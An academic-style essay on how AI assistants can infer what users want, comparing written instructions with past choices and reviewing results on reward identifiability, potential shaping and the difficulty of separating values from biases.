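Ellis and Huang tested whether a person's written instructions or their past choices better predicted their new choices. Each of the 267 participants made 13 lottery choices, then wrote instructions in a prompt with those choices still on the screen. They then made 13 new choices, which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 tried to predict, one from the person's earlier choices and the other from their prompt.

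| What the AI had | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two choices on easy questions | 68% |
| The person's own prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

The AI with no information was right 65 per cent of the time because people often agree about lotteries. Information about the individual raised accuracy by nine percentage points when it came from their choices and by six when it came from the prompt. Two choices from the harder questions were enough to match the prompt. The easy questions helped less, presumably because nearly everyone answers them the same way.

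Claude's prompts show that a written description can convey most of the information in a person's choices, but participants didn't write prompts like these. Theirs averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for Claude's. Participants used "highest" and "chance" five times as often as Claude, which used "expected" and "value" seven times as often as they did. The quality of the writing mattered more than which system read it. GPT-5.4 got 71 per cent right using its own prompts and 74 per cent using Claude's.

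Predictions were less accurate for participants with less orderly preferences, especially when based on prompts. Some people take a certain prize over an 80 per cent chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20 per cent chance of the larger prize to a 25 per cent chance of the smaller. Dividing both probabilities by four shouldn't change the choice of someone who weights the utility of each prize by its probability. This is one of several patterns related to a paradox described by the economist Maurice Allais, and Ellis and Huang's questions could reveal up to four of them in each person. Among participants who showed none, choices and prompts predicted about equally well. Each additional pattern was associated with a drop of 4.1 points in the prompt's accuracy and 2.6 points in that of the choices. A person can favour certainty without noticing it, and so leave it out of the prompt.

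Participants couldn't tell which method suited them. Their choices were the better predictor for 46 per cent of them, the prompt was better for 28 per cent, and the two tied for the rest. When participants without a tie had to pick one of the two agents to act for them, 56 per cent picked the better one, not significantly more than half. An assistant therefore shouldn't rely on users to decide whether it should follow their words or their past behaviour. Developers may be making that decision unintentionally. When the AI had both the prompt and the choices, and they pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the prompt 67 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 followed it 49 per cent of the time.

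Lotteries are a clean test because numbers describe the options completely and economics already has terms for people's attitudes to risk. But the test favours choices as evidence, since the new questions closely resembled the old ones. An email assistant would more often have to apply what it learned from one kind of email to another. Lotteries also involve no kindness, loyalty or honesty, and few people later regret how they chose between two of them. Because Ellis and Huang score every prediction against what the person then chose, a prompt that described how someone wished they chose, rather than how they actually chose, would count as wrong. They note that where people give in to temptation or want to look good, it may be unclear which preference is the true one.

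### Readers' tastes

Taste in fiction seems a better test of things people can't explain. In *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people about their reading habits, favourite genres and the qualities they look for in a text. Each person then read 100 pairs of passages of about 150 words and chose one from each pair. A model trained on 90 of a reader's choices predicted the other ten with 75.8 per cent accuracy, while the best methods that used the survey answers reached 61 to 63 per cent.

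The real gap is probably much smaller. Chung and colleagues tested the model after each of ten rounds of training and reported its best score on the test pairs. With only ten test pairs at a time, this inflates the score. If the ten versions had guessed independently at random, the best would have scored 74 per cent on average. Successive versions of one model resemble each other, so the true inflation is smaller, but it could still be large. A simpler model, which they didn't select in this way, reached about 62 per cent from a reader's own choices, compared with 61 per cent for a language model that saw only a reader's survey answers and demographic details.

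Chung and colleagues give three possible reasons why the survey helped so little. It may have asked the wrong questions, 60 readers may be too few to learn how answers relate to choices, or the answers may contradict the choices. The first is easy to believe, since knowing that someone reads crime novels to relax doesn't help much in predicting which of two short passages they will like.

### Why words and ratings come apart

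Chen found that whether people's priorities match their behaviour depends on how the analyst measures the attributes. In one comparison, a program measured each attribute from the text, scoring "factual and informative", for example, by counting numbers and capitalised words. In another, Chen used other participants' average opinion of the AI model that wrote the response.

When other people's opinions were used to measure an attribute, participants who gave it higher priority rewarded it more. Its weight rose by 0.85 points on a 100-point rating scale for each standard deviation of priority. With the text measures in the same analysis, the average rise was zero. The 0.85-point rise disappeared when Chen matched each priority with opinions about a different attribute, so it didn't just reflect a general liking for good models.

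The lens model, which psychologists have used since the 1950s, offers an explanation. A reader can't observe warmth or factuality directly, so they infer it from cues such as a greeting, a number or the length of the text. Suppose the email user truly has a weight of 1.0 on the warmth they perceive and −0.5 on each hundred words, but every extra hundred words also makes an email seem 0.2 warmer. An analyst who measures warmth by the greeting alone will find a length weight of

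l = −0.5 + 1.0 × 0.2 = −0.3

The user would say they dislike length more than the analyst's figure suggests, and the user and the analyst would both be right. Similarly, participants in PRISM saw longer responses as more factual. Length was also the strongest predictor of ratings among the features Chen measured, although the survey had no question about it.

Opinions averaged over many people are also more reliable than a count of capital letters, which could explain part of the difference. But participants' comments about length support the same conclusion. Participants could write feedback after each conversation, and Chen's program searched it for requests for shorter or longer answers. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones, but participants' priorities among the seven abstract attributes had no detectable relation to how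 they weighted length. To learn how long someone wants emails to be, an assistant would do better to ask about length than about "helpfulness".

The reasons people gave for choosing a response usually matched their own ratings of it, but the features the program measured hardly predicted those reasons. For example, people who said they chose a response for its creativity usually also rated it as creative. Participants gave their reasons and ratings at the same time, so some of the match may come from wanting to be consistent.

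Adding a person's own requests to a pooled model did not make predictions about that person much better. The pooled model put 65.8 per cent of pairs of responses in the right order, and the requests raised this by 0.13 percentage points. A better pooled model with no personal information raised it by 1.11 percentage points. *PRISM-X* (2026) also found only marginal gains from training on individuals' preferences.

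### Do people know their own weights?

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little direct access to the causes of their judgements. When people explain a choice, they draw on a theory of what usually causes such choices, so the explanation is right when the theory is. A user who says they chose an email for its friendly tone may have inferred this reason, as an onlooker would. If the actual reason was that the email appeared on the left, neither the user nor the onlooker would be likely to think of it. Later experimenters found that people will even explain choices they never made.

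More recent evidence suggests that people know themselves better than earlier work implied. In the studies reported in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, people chose between options with several attributes and then said how much weight they had given each attribute. The average correlation between the weights they reported and the weights that best fitted their choices ranged from 0.57 to 0.86. Between a third and a half of participants also identified the exact method they had used to choose, two to three times as many as expected by chance. Decision scientists had predicted that people would know much less about their weights.

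The setting may explain much of the difference. A participant shown a few labelled attributes can keep track of which ones they used, but someone reading two emails has to work out what differs.

Poor estimates of a person's weights can also be mistaken for poor self-knowledge. In PRISM, when Chen estimated each person's weights separately from two random halves of their conversations, the two sets correlated at only 0.02 on average. Weights estimated from all of a person's conversations would have a reliability of about 0.04, so their correlation with even a perfect self-report would be at most about 0.2, the square root of that reliability. Chen avoided this problem by testing across all participants at once whether weights varied with stated priorities. An assistant that compares one user's statement with a handful of clicks can't avoid it, so it shouldn't conclude from a mismatch that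 the user lacks insight.

The email user may also have had no settled weight to report. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it. When asked how much warmth matters, the user might think of friends and say "a lot", then choose a plain email for the bank an hour later. Neither answer is a mistake, even though the user had no fixed weight in mind beforehand. Asking about a particular email reduces the problem, because the user then constructs a preference for the case the assistant has to handle.

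### Tastes that are hard to put into words

Even someone who knows what they like may be unable to describe it. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure how much of a preference can be put into words. They collected 317 million human judgements of 2.8 million texts, including upvotes for stories, prizes for papers and decisions to accept software changes. One model predicted these judgements from criteria that an AI could check with a program or score from a written description. A second model used these criteria and also learned directly from the texts and judgements.

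For upvotes on short stories, the model with written criteria ranked an upvoted story above another with probability 0.665, and the directly trained model did so with probability 0.792. Guessing gives 0.5, so the criteria captured

(0.665 − 0.5) ÷ (0.792 − 0.5) = 57%

of what the second model could predict. Across fields, the share was at least 85 per cent in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61 and 85 per cent in humour, fiction and peer review. Jokes were easier to explain than the researchers expected.

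Spangher and colleagues searched at length for missing criteria and better wordings, but neither closed the gap. When two people looked at texts that the criteria undervalued, they often noticed clear writing, a twist or a new idea, but they found it hard to describe these qualities further. In the lottery experiment, by contrast, a better-written prompt recovered nearly everything, so someone whose lottery prompt is vague needs help with the wording. To convey a taste in stories, people may also have to show examples.

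The study measured tastes that many people share and treated individual quirks as noise, so it doesn't show how much of their own taste one person could describe. The gap tended to be wider where more people took part in the judgement, so it might be narrower for a single reader, though that reader would have to find the words without the help of researchers and search algorithms.

Relying on written criteria can also lead an assistant away from preferences the user left unsaid. Spangher and colleagues had the directly trained model and the model with written criteria rank the same sets of mostly AI-written texts. On average, the directly trained model's favourite came around the 70th percentile of the other model's ranking, while the favourite of the model with written criteria came only around the 60th percentile of the directly trained model's ranking. So choosing the draft that best fits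 the user's instructions may sacrifice more of the user's unstated taste than choosing by unstated taste would sacrifice fit with the instructions.

### What a statement can add

A person can state a condition such as "by default" or "if I ask" in a single sentence, but can't express it by choosing between two responses. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale quote one participant who said that an AI "should never sound human, unless otherwise asked", and others who wanted things to be age-appropriate for children. Their survey invited people to describe different contexts, so it doesn't show how often people would think of conditions unprompted.

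Suppose the email user likes warmth in general but dislikes it just as much in letters to the bank. "Be warm, except with the bank" conveys this immediately. To learn it from clicks, the assistant would have to offer warm and plain letters to the bank. With β = 1 and drafts of equal length, the user would pick the plain one 73 per cent of the time. Starting from even odds, the assistant would be 95 per cent confident that the user prefers plain letters to the bank once they led by three clicks. This would take about six clicks on average, and the assistant would have to repeat the process for the landlord.

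People can also state a value that they fail to act on. A video user who says "stop me after twenty minutes" and then watches for ninety has given the assistant information that isn't in their viewing history. People sometimes state values mainly because they sound good, but failing to act on a stated value doesn't show that the statement was insincere.

The person may also be unable to tell whether an option has the quality they want. When Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 PRISM conversations for accuracy, they found two in which the user had picked the response with the most mistakes. If those users wanted the truth, as many participants said they did, an assistant that learned from their choices would have learned to mislead them, and their stated wish for accuracy would have been a better guide.

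### Interviews by a language model

People describe their preferences better when someone asks them good questions. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 interview people for up to five minutes and then predict their answers to new questions. The 388 participants were divided among three subjects: which articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. GPT-4 asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions or made up examples for people to judge. Other participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences instead.

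Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than the written paragraphs in every subject, although the result for the moral questions was inconclusive. The other kinds of interview did better than the paragraphs in some cases and worse in others. People generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing a paragraph, and often less so. Their answers to the test questions were similar to those of people who hadn't been interviewed, so the interviews don't seem to have changed their minds.

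For email addresses, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with the written paragraphs than with no information. This may have been chance, but some people had written rules they didn't hold. One person wrote that an address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. They probably hadn't thought of universities, and a question about a .edu address would have reminded them.

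An interviewer can also ask about the trade-off that "keep it short" leaves open. The email assistant could ask, "If a plain version takes 100 words, would you still prefer a friendly one at 250?" and then ask the same about 350. If a user with the weights in the running example answered without error, they would say yes to 250 and no to 350. The assistant would then know that warmth is worth between 150 and 250 extra words to them.

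## Checking what unlimited data would leave undetermined

If an assistant knows that the most extra words a person would accept for a warmer reply is between 150 and 250, it can narrow the range by asking whether they would accept 200. Other uncertainties would remain however many questions it asked, because two different reward functions can lead a person to give the same answers to all of them. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out which differences between reward functions several kinds of evidence can't reveal, and when those differences matter.

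Let f be the rule that turns a reward function into unlimited data, such as the exact percentages for every pair of drafts. Skalse and colleagues put two reward functions in the same group if they produce the same data. The most an analyst can learn is which group the person's reward function belongs to. Now let g be whatever the analyst wants to work out from the reward, such as which draft to send. The data are good enough for that use if

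f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

for every pair of reward functions R₁ and R₂. For example, comparisons can't show whether every draft deserves ten more points, but an assistant that only has to choose between the drafts doesn't need to know.

The results below assume that the analyst knows how the person's reward leads to their behaviour, including the value of β. They therefore don't address the problem of telling people who are consistent from people who care a lot.

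### A commuter who might dislike the river

The commuter from earlier can turn left down a slow, ugly street (−1) to reach the river road (+2), or turn right for the motorway (0). Suppose there is also a back lane at the far end of the street, worth 0. A second reward function fits everything this commuter does:

| Stretch of road | True reward | Alternative reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ugly street | −1 | 2 |
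| River road, after the street | 2 | −1 |
| Back lane, after the street | 0 | −3 |
| Motorway | 0 | 0 |

Under the alternative reward function, the commuter loves the ugly street and dislikes the river. But each complete journey has the same total reward as before: 1 by the river, −1 by the lane and 0 by the motorway. At the end of the street, the river road still beats the lane by 2. With β = 1, both reward functions predict that the commuter turns left 73 per cent of the time and then takes the river road 88 per cent of the time.

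This is an example of potential shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described in 1999. The analyst picks a number Φ(s), called a potential, for each situation s, with zero for the end of the journey. The new reward for going from s to s′ by action a is

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the table, γ is 1, the junction at the end of the street has a potential of 3, and everywhere else has 0. The street gains 3 because it leads to the junction, and both roads out of the junction lose 3. On any journey, the commuter loses on leaving a place the potential they gained on arriving, so only the potential of the starting point affects the total. The commuter can't change where they start, so shaping never changes which action is best.

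An assistant that drives the same commute can use either reward function. But if it is deciding whether to suggest a Sunday drive along the river, the choice matters, because one function assigns the river a value of +2 and the other −1.

### What each kind of evidence leaves open

| Unlimited evidence | Reward functions that still fit |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations by someone who never errs | All those with the same best actions |
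| Demonstrations that follow the Boltzmann model | Potential shaping, and redistribution between an action's possible outcomes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole journeys | Potential shaping with the same potential at every starting point |
| Noisy comparisons of any stretches of behaviour | Only changes to the reward of impossible steps |
| Error-free comparisons of any stretches of behaviour | Some or all of those that keep the same order, depending on the setting |

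Someone who never errs reveals the least. If the commuter always turns left, the river road might be worth 2 or 200. An analyst can give each situation any value Ψ(s), provided the best actions achieve exactly that value and every other action falls short of it:

E[R′(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s), with equality only for the best actions

where E is the average over the outcomes s′ that the action might lead to. Even this result assumes that when several actions are equally good, the person sometimes takes each of them. Otherwise a reward of zero everywhere would fit any behaviour at all.

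With Boltzmann demonstrations, the percentages also show how much better one action is than another. That rules out the 200 but not potential shaping or what Skalse and colleagues call redistribution. Suppose again that the river road floods one morning in four, and that the commuter finds out only after turning on to it. The road is worth 2 when clear and −2 when flooded, so it averages 1. The commuter would behave identically if it were worth 1 either way, or 0 when clear and 4 when flooded. Formally, any R′ fits if E[R′(s, a, s′)] = E[R(s, a, s′)] for every action.

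Comparisons can separate these outcomes. The commuter with the true reward picks a drive on a clear river road over one on a flooded river road 98 per cent of the time. If both drives were worth 1, the commuter would pick each half the time.

Comparisons of whole journeys still can't show whether the commuter likes the street or the river, because each journey from home has the same total under both reward functions. But they can rule out some kinds of shaping. Suppose the commuter sometimes sets off from the gym, and a rival reward function gives the gym a potential of 5 and home a potential of 0. Every drive from the gym then loses 5 points. Comparing a drive from the gym with one from home would reveal this, but the commuter's own driving can't, because at the gym they choose only among drives that start there.

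To learn about the street alone, the analyst has to ask about the street alone. The proof for noisy comparisons of any stretches compares a single step with a stretch in which nothing happens, whose reward is zero. If P is the share of the time that the person prefers the step, then

R(s, a, s′) = (1 ÷ β) × log(P ÷ (1 − P))

Under the true reward, the commuter prefers the ugly street to doing nothing 27 per cent of the time, and log(0.27 ÷ 0.73) is −1. Under the alternative reward, they would prefer it 88 per cent of the time. In practice, it is hard to word this question so that a person answers it as intended. Someone who has to get to work may answer as though the street still led to the river.

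### Why mistakes carry information

Comparisons with Boltzmann noise determine more than perfect ones. Perfect comparisons give only the order of the options (ordinal information), while comparisons with Boltzmann noise also give the size of the gaps between them (cardinal information). People who follow the Boltzmann model make more mistakes when two options are close in value, so the rate of mistakes measures the gap.

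The sizes of the gaps between rewards matter when outcomes are uncertain, as with the risky joke in an email. Suppose a commuter who makes no errors ranks the river road when clear above the motorway, and the motorway above the river road when flooded. That order fits both rewards of 2, 0 and −2 and rewards of 2, 0 and −10. If the river road floods one morning in four, its average reward is 1 in the first case and −1 in the second, compared with 0 for the motorway, so an assistant that knows only the order can't tell which road to take. Skalse and colleagues found that most of the kinds of evidence they studied are enough to find the best behaviour in a fixed setting, with error-free comparisons a notable exception. Choices with Boltzmann noise would distinguish the two cases, because the commuter would choose the flooded road over the motorway 12 per cent of the time if its reward were −2,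 and almost never if it were −10.

Error-free choices can reveal how much more a person values one option than another if the options are varied enough. An email user who chooses without error among only the four drafts reveals just how they rank them. If offered drafts of every length, the same user would switch from warm to plain at exactly 200 extra words, which gives the trade-off between warmth and length. Choices between gambles can also reveal how much a person values each outcome. If a flooded road is worth −2 to the commuter, they would be indifferent between the motorway and the river road when the chance of a flood is one in two. If it is worth −10, they would be indifferent when the chance is one in six. Error-free choices between gambles over whole journeys leave only the overall scale and some potential shaping undetermined, provided people weight each outcome by its probability,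 which many participants in Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment did not do.

Inferring the size of preference gaps from noise depends just as heavily on an assumption. Skalse and colleagues point out that many other kinds of noise wouldn't reveal the gaps. Suppose a user always knows which draft they prefer but clicks the wrong one 10 per cent of the time, whatever the drafts. Every pair then splits 90 to 10, so the percentages reveal only the order of the drafts. An analyst who assumed Boltzmann noise would infer a gap of 2.2 points for every pair.

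A bias can be informative in the same way if the analyst knows about it. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person stands near a hole, with rewards of different sizes in two directions. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so their behaviour shows nothing about the rewards. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward.

### One reply to one prompt

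Most uses of an email assistant are simpler than a commute. The user gives a prompt, a reply follows and the episode ends. If the reward depends only on the prompt and the reply, there is nothing to redistribute. There is also no later step for a potential to change, and since the potential at the end is zero, shaping reduces to

R′(prompt, reply) = R(prompt, reply) − Φ(prompt)

so it adds or subtracts the same amount for every reply to a given prompt.

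Now take two replies, a and b. If the user writes their own replies according to the Boltzmann model, then

log P(a) − log P(b) = β × (R(a) − R(b))

If the user instead compares the two replies, the log-odds of choosing a over b are also β × (R(a) − R(b)). The email user writes the short warm email 46 per cent of the time and the long warm one 28 per cent. When comparing the two, the user picks the short one 62 per cent of the time and the long one 38 per cent. Both ratios are about 1.65, whose logarithm is 0.5, the true difference in reward.

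With unlimited data and a correct model of the user, demonstrations and comparisons both determine the reward up to a constant for each prompt. In practice, one can be better than the other because a limited amount of it reveals more, or because its assumptions fail less badly. For example, the email user who couldn't write a short warm email would have misled an analyst with any number of demonstrations.

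The unknown constants matter if the assistant has to compare across prompts, for example to decide whether a good reply to the landlord is worth more than a good reply to a friend. Once a conversation has several turns, the full ambiguity from potential shaping applies again. If a user lets the assistant ask a question before it writes a draft, they may enjoy the question or merely put up with it to get a better draft, as the commuter puts up with the street.

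### What endless instructions would fix

The same test works for stated preferences. Suppose the user can say only "be warm" or "keep it short", and that, as in Jeon and colleagues' model, each instruction is worth the average value of the drafts that fit it. The log-odds of saying "be warm" are then (w + l)/2, where w and l are the weights on warmth and length. However often the user repeats the choice, the analyst learns only that w + l = 0.5. The true weights of 1.0 and −0.5 fit, but so do 0 and 0.5, which describe someone who is indifferent to warmth and likes long emails.

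If the user can also say "be warm and keep it short", the log-odds of saying this rather than "be warm" are −0.5 × l. Those log-odds give l = −0.5, and w must then be 1.0. How much unlimited instructions can determine therefore depends on what the user can express, and a free-text box lets the user express far more than a menu does.

A statement can also settle what behaviour leaves open. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) lets almost any piece of evidence serve as a constraint on the reward function, even one as specific as "this step is worth 80 per cent of that whole route". A commuter who says "I only put up with that street to get to the river" rules out the alternative reward, which no number of commutes would do.

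### When circumstances change

Redistribution does no harm while the chance of a flood stays at one in four. Suppose that in spring the river road floods every other morning. Here are four pairs of rewards that fit the commuter's earlier behaviour equally well:

| Clear road | Flooded road | Average, floods one day in four | Average, floods one day in two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
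| −8 | 28 | 1 | 10 |
| 12 | −32 | 1 | −10 |

An analyst could put any number in the last column by choosing suitable numbers for the first two. Skalse and colleagues prove this in general. Given any reward function and any change in the probabilities of what actions lead to, you can pick any values for the actions whose probabilities have changed, and another reward function will give those values while still fitting all the old behaviour. A reward function that fits perfectly in one setting can therefore be almost unconstrained in another, even when the two differ only slightly.

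The two users who liked warm emails for different reasons are an everyday example, because we could tell them apart only with an email that needed no reply.

The result depends on letting the reward vary with the outcome. Redistribution becomes impossible if the analyst assumes that the commuter cares only about turning on to the river road, not about what they find there. But most people who have driven through a flood do care about what they find. Common sense also rules out the third row, which has the commuter enjoying a flood by 28 points, but it is less help in deciding whether the commuter mildly dislikes floods or dreads them.

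### Several settings, or a cautious choice

The most direct remedy is to watch the same person in more than one setting. If x is the reward for a clear road and y is the reward for a flooded one, the commuter's behaviour before spring gives 0.75x + 0.25y = 1, and their behaviour in spring gives 0.5x + 0.5y = 0. Only x = 2 and y = −2 satisfy both equations.

A second setting can also rule out potential shaping. Suppose roadworks divert the ugly street on to the motorway, and the reward for the street stays the same wherever it leads. Turning left is now worth −1 under the true reward, so the commuter does it 27 per cent of the time, whereas under the alternative it would be worth 2 and they would do it 88 per cent of the time. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove more generally that if a person's behaviour follows the maximum-entropy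 model, observing it under the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, determines the reward up to a constant.

The second environment must be sufficiently different from the first. If the council merely closed the back lane, both reward functions would still fit. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a test for this. The second environment doesn't settle the matter if the analyst can get the same alternative reward in both environments by shaping the reward with one potential in the first and another in the second.

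An analyst who can choose the environments needs few of them to infer a person's reward function. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh distinguish representational ambiguity, such as an added constant, from experimental ambiguity, which comes from having seen too few situations. They regard the first kind as superficial. Their algorithm estimates a reward over d states to within ε using a number of environments that grows only with log(d ÷ ε), so doubling the number of states adds a fixed number of environments. They also give a method for analysts with a restricted choice of environments and only a few demonstrations from each. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), they and Nan Jiang studied the case of many tasks, aiming to predict what the person would want in new ones.

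Floods, roadworks and holidays let an assistant observe a commuter's choices under some different conditions without changing the city itself. The assistant can also ask about imaginary settings. The equations hold only if the person's reward is the same in all of these settings. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) assumes that different agents share a reward function, which is harder to believe than that one person's reward stays the same across two seasons.

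When more settings aren't available, Lazzati and Metelli suggest judging each option by its worst case across all the reward functions that still fit. They criticise Skalse and colleagues' test because it shows only whether the ambiguity could cause a failure, not how bad it would be. Suppose the assistant has data only from before the spring, knows that nobody prefers a flooded road to a clear one, and assumes that a flood can be no worse than −8. In spring, the river road could be worth from −2 to 1, compared with 0 for the motorway. If the assistant has to pick one road, it takes the motorway, because the river road could turn out 2 points worse than the motorway, while the motorway could turn out at most 1 point worse than the river road.

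Most existing methods would instead pick one reward function that fits and act as though it were true, which might lead the assistant to choose the river road. Lazzati and Metelli call the remaining worst-case loss, here 1 point, the uninformativeness of the data for that use. If this loss is too large, the assistant needs more evidence. The weakness of this approach is that an extreme candidate counts as much as a likely one. If the assistant had allowed a flood to be as bad as −32, the worst case for the river road would have risen from 2 points to 10 without any new evidence.

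### Separating values from mistakes

So far the analyst has known how the person turns values into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens if the analyst has to learn this too. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which takes a reward function and returns behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and errors. An analyst who sees behaviour π looks for a pair (p, R) such that p(R) = π.

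Every reward function belongs to such a pair, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces π regardless. Three absurd explanations therefore fit any behaviour:

- The person wants nothing, and acts this way by fixed habit.
- The person wants only to do exactly what they do at each moment, and does it perfectly.
- The person wants to avoid doing exactly what they do, and always picks the worst action by their own lights.

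If p and R fit the data, so does the reward −R with a planner that treats every reward as its opposite. For the email user, the weights become −1.0 on warmth and +0.5 on length, with β = −1. The two minus signs cancel in the Boltzmann formula, so the user's percentages stay the same. But an assistant that maximised −R would send long, plain emails, the user's least favourite.

Observing the person in new settings doesn't help, since the mirror image makes the right prediction in all of them. The assistant also can't find an action that is harmless regardless of what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever the assistant does, its regret will be at least half the maximum possible under some reward function.

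Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out either the explanation by fixed habit or the mirror image. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation must reproduce the behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. The explanation by fixed habit adds only a few characters to that program. The mirror image needs only a few characters more than the sensible explanation.

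They also argue that the sensible explanation is much longer than the absurd ones, because it has to describe bias in so much detail. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods. A full account would need to explain why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and specify how strong it is in this person.

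That step is the weakest, and Armstrong and Mindermann label it a conjecture. If people really do act on values distorted by biases, the shortest program that produces their behaviour might have that structure, even if the program is long. But the argument about the mirror image doesn't need the conjecture, and it is enough to make the method useless, because the method can't tell a person's values from their opposite.

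### What people assume about each other

People work out what others want all the time, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what humans tend to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. They call these normative assumptions and argue that nobody could learn them from observation alone.

Their example is a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat it only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and think she will win because the odds favor her, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think he will because he seems confident. Her rewards in the two cases are exact negatives of each other. Most onlookers would assume she wants the money.

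They would also look for more evidence, such as what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards. This helps only if they assume that she acts sensibly on what she knows. In principle, an analyst could look inside Alice's head to see whether she was calculating odds or studying Bob, but would still have to work out which brain activity corresponded to which.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how much could be learned under modest assumptions. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This alone doesn't rule out the mirror image, so they also assumed either that the analyst knows what the person wants in some of the tasks or that the person plans close to optimally.

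Shah and colleagues simulated twelve people moving around grids with seven rewarding or punishing squares. Some were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and some misjudged the risk of slipping. A neural network learned how each of them planned, and then inferred their rewards. Shah and colleagues scored each method by the share of the best possible reward that an ideal planner would collect using the inferred rewards.

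| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assume the person is optimal | 67.0% |
| Assume the Boltzmann model | 79.7% |
| Learn how the person plans from tasks with known goals | 89.5% |
| Learn planning and rewards together, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learn planning and rewards together from scratch | 2.6% |

The last row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. For simulated people who chose optimally, the method in that row predicted 72 per cent of their moves on new grids, more than any other method in the study, but the rewards it inferred were worthless. An assistant can therefore predict a person's behaviour well without having learned anything about what they want.

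The network used to learn the biases was an imperfect planner, which lowered the score. For an optimal person, replacing it with an exact planner raised the score from about 87 per cent to 98. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the biases, but their figures are more favourable to learning than that. Across all twelve simulated people, the exact planner averaged only 72 per cent, because it did very badly with some who chose noisily. The bigger obstacle for an assistant is that the methods used 8,000 demonstrations from each person.

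Tasks with known goals could still be useful on a small scale. An assistant might ask the user to pick drafts for a stranger who wants emails as short as possible. If the user picks the shorter draft 90 per cent of the time, β is positive, at least in this task. The assistant might also ask for the friendliest email the user can write in a hundred words, and find that they can't write a friendly one. Both tests assume that the user is trying to do what the assistant asked, and that they choose for themselves the same way they choose for the stranger. Shah and colleagues themselves doubt that people have the same biases in very different tasks. Skalse and Abate point out that Armstrong and Mindermann's result concerns an analyst who learns the planner and the reward from a single stream of data. Tasks with known goals provide a second stream, but the analyst has to assume what the person wants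 in those tasks.

### Whether comparisons and statements escape

Choosing between two drafts and answering a question are both behaviour, so the argument applies to them too. The mirror-image email user gives the same answers to every comparison, and every statement fits a planner that makes people say the opposite of what they want. Christiano, in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), imagines an analyst with a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, including how the person would reply to every possible question. Christiano thought that inferring what the person wants from this table was still a wide-open problem.

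But comparisons and statements need assumptions that are easier to accept than those demonstrations need. An analyst needs a theory of habit, temptation and foresight to interpret ninety minutes of scrolling. The analyst need only assume that people usually pick the option they prefer when asked, to interpret a choice between two short emails. Interpreting "stop me after twenty minutes" requires assuming that the user is sincere and means by these words what other people mean, and an assistant that converses in English already relies on that assumption.

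The analyst can also learn from a person's statements what to count as a mistake. If the scroller says "ignore what I do after midnight", the assistant no longer has to guess whether the late-night viewing reflects their values. Armstrong and Mindermann warn against relying too heavily on such statements, because people's judgements of their own rationality are unstable. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found in 1974 that people disagreed about the rational answer to Allais's paradox, and that some changed their minds after hearing arguments for the other side. The order of the questions can also change how people describe their values.

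How much this matters depends on the task. Christiano expects simple models of error to work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people behave roughly rationally. These models are much less likely to work for designing a city or running a company. The problem is hardest to avoid for an assistant that is supposed to do better than the person, because it has to identify which parts of their behaviour to leave out.

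## Checking for systematic bias in each kind of evidence

To decide which parts of a person's behaviour to leave out, an analyst has to tell noise from bias. Noise averages out as the data grow because it pushes choices in either direction. Bias pushes them the same way every time, so more data of the same kind make the analyst more certain of a wrong answer.

Suppose the email assistant always shows the long warm draft on the right and the short plain one on the left, and the user slightly favours whatever is on the right. This bias adds 0.3 to the log-odds of picking the warm draft, so the user picks it 69 per cent of the time instead of 62. The true gap in reward between the drafts is 0.5, but the estimate of that gap converges to 0.8. After ten clicks, the 95 per cent confidence interval contains both values. After a thousand, it runs from about 0.67 to 0.93, which excludes the true value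 of 0.5.

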